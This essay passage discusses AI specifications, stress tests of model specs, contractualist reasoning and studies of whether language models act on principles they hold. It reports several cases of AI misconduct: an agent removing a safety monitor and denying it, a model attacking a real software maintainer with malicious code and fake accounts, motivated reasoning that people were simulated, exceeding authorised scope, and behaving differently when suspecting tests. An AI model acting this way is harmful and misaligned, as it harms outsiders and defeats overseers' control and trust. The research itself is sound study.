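Developers of language models now write long texts describing how they want the models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They use texts like these in training, for example to judge which of two responses is better. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that where the principles conflict or give too little guidance, whoever ranks the responses must use a lot of discretion.

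In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases automatically. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. One request was for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The researchers added versions in which the user clearly favoured one value, for a total of more than 410,000 scenarios, and concentrated on about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

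Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

These figures measure disagreements between models, which can arise without any contradiction in a text, because the companies want different things from their models and the requests were meant to be difficult. The evidence from five OpenAI models is more direct, because OpenAI had trained them all to follow the same published Model Spec. Three models judged compliance by majority vote. In a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, all five answers failed in 1.1% of cases. In a sample where the five models disagreed strongly with one another, all five failed in 5.1%. When very different answers all fail, there may be no answer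 that would pass.

In one such case, a user asked for information that might be dangerous but might also serve legitimate research. Answering would break a safety principle, and refusing would break the principle of assuming the best intentions. Other problems came from vague wording. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted an answer because everything in it was accurate, while another rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it unreliable.

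The 5.1% figure is uncertain because any two judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time, and it counts answers they found ambiguous as failures. Some failures may also reflect errors by the models rather than flaws in the text. Even so, the method is valuable because it finds cases that a specification's writers may never have imagined.

The method can't find every conflict. The 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, of which the researchers sampled less than 3%. They also form about 6 billion groups of three, which the method doesn't test. It could therefore miss conflicts that appear only when three principles apply together, like the one among Addition, Equality and Quality.

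### Firm rules and judgement

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of its rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A *chain of command* determines whose instructions apply. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The chain of command is one answer to the economists' question of who decides when a contract doesn't cover a situation.

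OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Spec's division between firm rules and defaults. The firm rules are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on contributing to catastrophic risks, and neither users nor developers can override them. Defaults are best guesses for when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI compares the Spec to a national constitution, which also can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to interpret it. OpenAI doesn't expect more intelligent models to make written principles unnecessary, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

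The October version gives judgement a larger role. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the limits of this. It warns that a model which follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases people didn't anticipate, but that one which privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

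The same approach applies to instructions from OpenAI, including the Spec itself. It conflicts with indirect normativity, in which the agent acts on predictions of this kind. OpenAI's approach seems safer when the person is available to ask, because a wrong prediction then leads only to a question.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on judgement than on rules. It mostly describes what Claude should weigh in reaching a decision, because Anthropic wants Claude to act well in situations that rules might fail to anticipate. One reason for this approach is that Claude is capable enough to use judgement, just as people trust experienced professionals to do more than follow a checklist. Another is that training Claude to follow a narrow rule might change its behaviour more broadly. The constitution gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend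 professional help when someone discusses their emotions. If Claude learned to follow that rule even when it didn't help the person, it might learn more generally to put protecting itself ahead of other people's needs.

Anthropic also says that firm rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, so it keeps a few "hard constraints" for the highest-stakes cases. For example, Claude must never help anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop other people from doing the same. The constitution notes that Claude can therefore always satisfy all of them at once by refusing.

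The authors therefore know, without having to imagine every situation, that the hard constraints are consistent. The hospital's two admission rules are not guaranteed to be consistent, because one requires action and doing nothing can break it. A list of only prohibitions is one kind of objective that people can check, although refusing may still be wrong.

Neither text removes the difficulty of applying principles to hard cases. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec's five values often conflict and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the answer is unclear. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, says a constitution's success depends on training a model to follow its letter and spirit, which is especially hard in situations nobody anticipated.

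### Correcting the text later

Authors who can't foresee every implication can still revise the text when problems appear. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, using public feedback, internal testing and experience with new products. It usually aims to keep the text no more than about three months ahead of its models' behavior. It also says that some cases appear only when very large numbers of people use a model.

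Suppose a certain conflict arises once in ten million conversations. Testers who try 100,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, it will arise about ten times daily. Deployment is therefore much more likely than testing to reveal rare problems, but users are exposed to them in the meantime.

Relying on later revision is acceptable when mistakes are visible and reversible, as with a badly worded default about tone. It works less well if a system hides its mistakes. Constantin reports that, the week before the October update, OpenAI said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Revision also comes too late for an irreversible mistake, so prohibitions on the worst outcomes have to be in place from the start.

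### Working out what people would agree to

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a way to decide when to follow a rule and when to think further. Their ideal is *contractualism*, the view that the right action is the one everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. It is usually impractical to work out what everyone would agree to, so an agent should use less demanding substitutes. It could apply a rule, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or simulate a negotiation between the people involved. In some cases it should bring real people together to decide.

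They treat rules as stored results of earlier agreements, which explains why rules usually work and when to make exceptions. A town might ban noise after 10 p.m. because most people want to sleep, but enforcing the ban would serve nobody if every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. Similarly, if the purpose of the senior doctor's signature is to have an experienced person review each admission, everyone might accept approval by telephone at half past midnight.

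The agent chooses a method by comparing each one's expected benefit with the resources it uses. One way to measure the benefit is to multiply the people's gains. A plan that gives two people gains of 2 and 3 scores 6, while a plan that gives one of them 5 and the other nothing scores 0. As with obtaining a digit of pi, simulating a negotiation is worthwhile only if the expected increase in score outweighs the resources it uses.

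Levine and colleagues tested the idea by giving language models 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner, a research collaborator, is unreachable. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in half of the cases, while in the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computation and did well when the usual rule was right, but badly when it wasn't. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both kinds of case but used the most computation. Models told to choose a method first did well with less computation than negotiation required, and the smallest model gained the most from this instruction.

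This shows that models can trade effort for accuracy when told how, but not that simulated negotiation finds the right answer, because the researchers wrote the cases and used the negotiated solution to define the correct answers. The cases also fell into two clearly distinct types. In practice, an agent has to notice that a situation is unusual before it can decide to think harder, and situations the designers failed to foresee may look ordinary to the agent. Estimating the benefit of each method also takes effort, which brings back the regress of deciding how long to spend deciding.

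This proposal and OpenAI's approach differ on the protected file. An agent that simulates a negotiation may predict that the collaborator would agree, and then open the file. Under the October Spec, the agent should not treat that prediction as permission. OpenAI's caution seems right, because an agent seeking access has a reason to predict agreement. A reasonable compromise would let an agent rely on imagined agreement only when it can reverse the action and tells the people affected. It could move a colleague's meeting but not open a private file, because it can't undo having read it.

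## Language models that hold the premises and miss the conclusion

A written objective guides an agent only if the agent works out what the text implies in the case at hand and then acts on that conclusion. Researchers can test both steps in a language model by checking that it has the premises, asking it for the conclusion, and observing what it does.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant says it would never send a patient's records to an outsider. It has read that Mr Hall works for an insurance company. Mr Hall then asks for a patient's records, and the assistant sends them. There are at least three possible explanations:

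- The assistant did not *derive* the conclusion that sending the records would break its rule.
- It had derived the conclusion, or would have if asked, but did not *bring it to bear* when the request arrived.
- It took the conclusion into account, but its stated value did not *guide* its action, perhaps because completing the request counted for more.

More time to think could fix a failure to derive the conclusion, and a reminder could fix a failure to use it. Neither would help if the stated value doesn't influence what the assistant does.

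### Combining two facts

The simplest tests involve facts rather than values. They use *two-hop* questions, such as where a particular novel's author was born. To answer, a model has to identify the author and then recall that person's birthplace. Researchers usually make the model answer without writing any reasoning, so it has to combine the facts inside its network.

In an early study, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models including OpenAI's GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the models could not have seen the answers before. The models failed to combine two invented facts, though they could succeed when one of the two was real.

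Smaller models still struggle with questions that take more than one step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested gave a person's birth year correctly at least 99% of the time on one-step questions. When the models had to go through another person to reach the year, most did little better than guessing. Only the standard models with 8 billion parameters got about half the answers right, and adding 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

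Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, investigated whether the way developers train models causes this failure. They built small networks that pass the linking name, such as the novel's author, to a second round of processing. Two of the three versions got almost every question right when trained to predict only the answers. When the networks were trained to predict every token, as developers normally do, accuracy rose and then fell. They could still recall both facts but no longer performed the second step.

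The largest recent models do much better. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of one set of two-hop questions right, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 46%. Gemini's score rose to 60% when a string of counting numbers followed the question, which added no information but gave the model more computation to work with.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. In one question, the model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts. When the question identified Belgrade only as the capital furthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time. When Astra also had to identify the Danube from Einstein's birthplace, its accuracy fell to 20%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on the shortest version and 0% on the other two.

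Values can't explain these failures, because nothing in the questions gives a model a reason to prefer a wrong answer. The effect of the counting numbers suggests that in many cases the model failed to derive the conclusion with the computation available. But Zhang and Chen's networks might have found the linking name and then not used it. Researchers could check by looking for a trace of the linking name inside a network when it answers wrongly. If the name is there, the network completed the first step but failed to use the result in the second.

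### Forecasts that do not fit together

Joyce's argument against incoherent credences, described earlier, also gives a way to measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) does this with a hypothetical trader who bets against the forecasts.

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that two hospitals will merge, a 50% chance that a ward will close if they do, and a 40% chance that both will happen. The first two forecasts imply a 25% chance of both. The trader replaces the three forecasts with coherent ones of about 55%, 59% and 32%. On a score based on the logarithm of each probability, these beat the model's forecasts by about 0.026 whatever happens. If the model had given both events a 25% chance of happening together, the trader could not have guaranteed any gain.

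This check works before anyone knows whether the hospitals will merge, but it doesn't show why the model's answers are inconsistent. The model may not have multiplied the probabilities, or it may have answered in three separate conversations and thought of different considerations in each, as a person with fragmented beliefs might.

An experiment could ask the questions separately and then together, and repeat both versions while allowing long reasoning. If asking them together makes the answers consistent without long reasoning, the model could already do the arithmetic but was not connecting its forecasts. If the answers become consistent only after long reasoning, the model probably needed more computation to derive the connection. Long reasoning in separate conversations could make the forecasts less consistent, because each conversation might rely on different evidence.

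### Predicting their own behaviour

A model that understood what its values implied should be able to predict how it would act in a described situation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests of this ability. Models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were fairly good at predicting their own answers to hypothetical prompts, but when two decision rules applied equally well to a case, models were barely better than chance at predicting which they would use.

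In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' predictions about broader patterns in their own behaviour. They used 12 model set-ups from six developers and nine evaluations, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies. One evaluation measures how often a model gives in, on each academic subject, when a user objects to a correct answer. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give in on any subject.

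The table shows how well several kinds of prediction matched the models' behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with behaviour, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer when the choice is framed as a conflict between its stated values | 0.09 |
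| Its answer after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| Its answer after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models were therefore no better at assessing themselves than at assessing AI agents in general. They also judged themselves more favourably, estimating from a description alone that their own rates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

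Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting themselves. A small amount of reasoning barely changed the predictions made from descriptions. It improved predictions made from the exact questions for two of three frontier models, but their predictions about AI agents in general also improved.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through a model's network represents its behaviour across many situations. If so, the main problem is that the model has not derived the conclusion. Its weights largely determine how often it will give in to a user, just as a program determines its output, but the model would have to run on many cases to find out.

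The flattering bias points to a different problem, which is that models fail to apply some of what they know to themselves. In one evaluation of harmful behaviour, models denied that they or any other named model would ever misbehave, but gave varied answers about AI agents in general, so they evidently had some relevant knowledge. The low correlation for stated values could also mean that those values do little to guide behaviour, although a model may just be bad at predicting which value it will act on when they conflict.

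Researchers could separate these possibilities by training a model on its own behavioural record and then measuring it again. If the model then correctly predicted that it would break a stated principle, and still broke it, ignorance would not be the explanation. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this kind of training, it improved some predictions but also changed the model's behaviour, so its predictions partly described its behaviour before the training. Researchers might have to repeat the training and measurement until the predictions and the behaviour stop changing.

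Other studies have compared what models say they value with what they do, and Blandfort and Pawar report that the results conflict. Some studies find persistent gaps, while others find that stated preferences predict behaviour in particular settings. The stress test of written specifications in the previous section compares answers with a developer's text rather than with principles the model has stated, so it doesn't settle this conflict.

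### A security test, replayed

The clearest evidence that a model can hold a principle and fail to act on it comes from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network while leaving it connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

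Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have behaved differently if it had known the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode without internet access. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

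With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven models compared, including some from OpenAI, often continued in circumstances where they said that continuing would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. But the result depends partly on the wording. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three, all from Anthropic.

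In the runs with many clarifications, the model gave the right answer when someone asked, so an inability to derive the conclusion can't explain those runs. Often the model seems not to have considered the question unprompted. Depending on the model, between 43% and 89% of the runs that continued the attack contained no explicit reasoning about real-world harm, which fits a model that could derive the conclusion but didn't apply it.

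In other runs, models considered the harm but then argued that it wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as proof that its surroundings were artificial, although the year really was 2026.

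In some answers, the model inferred that the maintainer could not be a stranger, because a responsible exercise would never involve attacking one. This mistake is the most revealing because the model did use the principle against harming outsiders, but to decide what the facts were instead of what to do about them.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. All the invalid arguments they found favoured continuing, and Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because most things in a hacking exercise are simulated, and a model that expects this will tend to err towards continuing. The difference between models is harder to explain this way, since they faced the same exercise.

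A better test would reverse the incentive. Researchers could give the model a task it can complete only if a certain person is real, such as getting advice from an independent expert. If it then made bad arguments that simulated people were real, its task would be shaping its beliefs. If it still tended to call people simulated, the cause would more likely be a fixed expectation about exercises.

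In separate incidents, Anthropic found two problems with its models. One was biased reasoning about whether they were on the real internet, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. Biased reasoning interferes with deriving the conclusion, whereas recklessness means that the value isn't guiding the action. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to cover every run.

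### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could interrupt a model just before a harmful action and try three variations. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Variation | Model can't derive the conclusion | Model doesn't bring it to bear | Value doesn't guide action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a copy of the model whether the action would harm a real person | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer |
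| Make the model answer that question itself, then let it continue | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Tell the model, without giving an order, that the action would harm a real person | Stops | Stops | Continues |

The "DO NOT ATTACK" section resembles the last variation but includes an order. It stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, so the model could usually obey a prohibition. That doesn't show whether it would have stopped for the maintainer's sake. Stating the harm plainly, without an order, would test this, because the model would have nothing to work out and no instruction to follow.

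A correct answer from a copy shows only that the model can derive the conclusion, because the question may prompt an inference that the working model never made. Motivated reasoning would produce another pattern, in which a fresh copy answers correctly but the model answers wrongly in the middle of its task. The replay offers some evidence of this, since Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it went on working.

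These tests are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 new simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. That may be a real improvement, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment.

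### What mathematical ability shows

GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In AISI's 100 scenarios, it attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's output also described the results it was receiving as fabricated in 89% of the AISI runs, so these runs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on a real network. OpenAI's own test of whether models exceed their authorised scope gave the opposite ranking, with 0% for Astra and 48% for Sol without its usual safeguards. Given these conflicting results, a high mathematics score is little evidence of whether a model will stay within its task.

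If a system that can solve research problems sends Mr Hall the records, the difficulty of the inference is not the cause. When a model with strong mathematical ability fails on a short argument like this one, the other two explanations are the likely ones. Long arguments are different, because even a highly skilled agent can't work out a remote digit of pi without enough computing resources.

A mathematics problem also comes with its question already stated, whereas an agent pursuing a goal has to notice, while busy with something else, that one of its principles applies. If a hospital asks a current model whether the hospital's two admission rules can conflict, the model should answer correctly in seconds. But while working through a night's admissions, the same model might reach the patient at half past midnight without having considered whether the rules can conflict.
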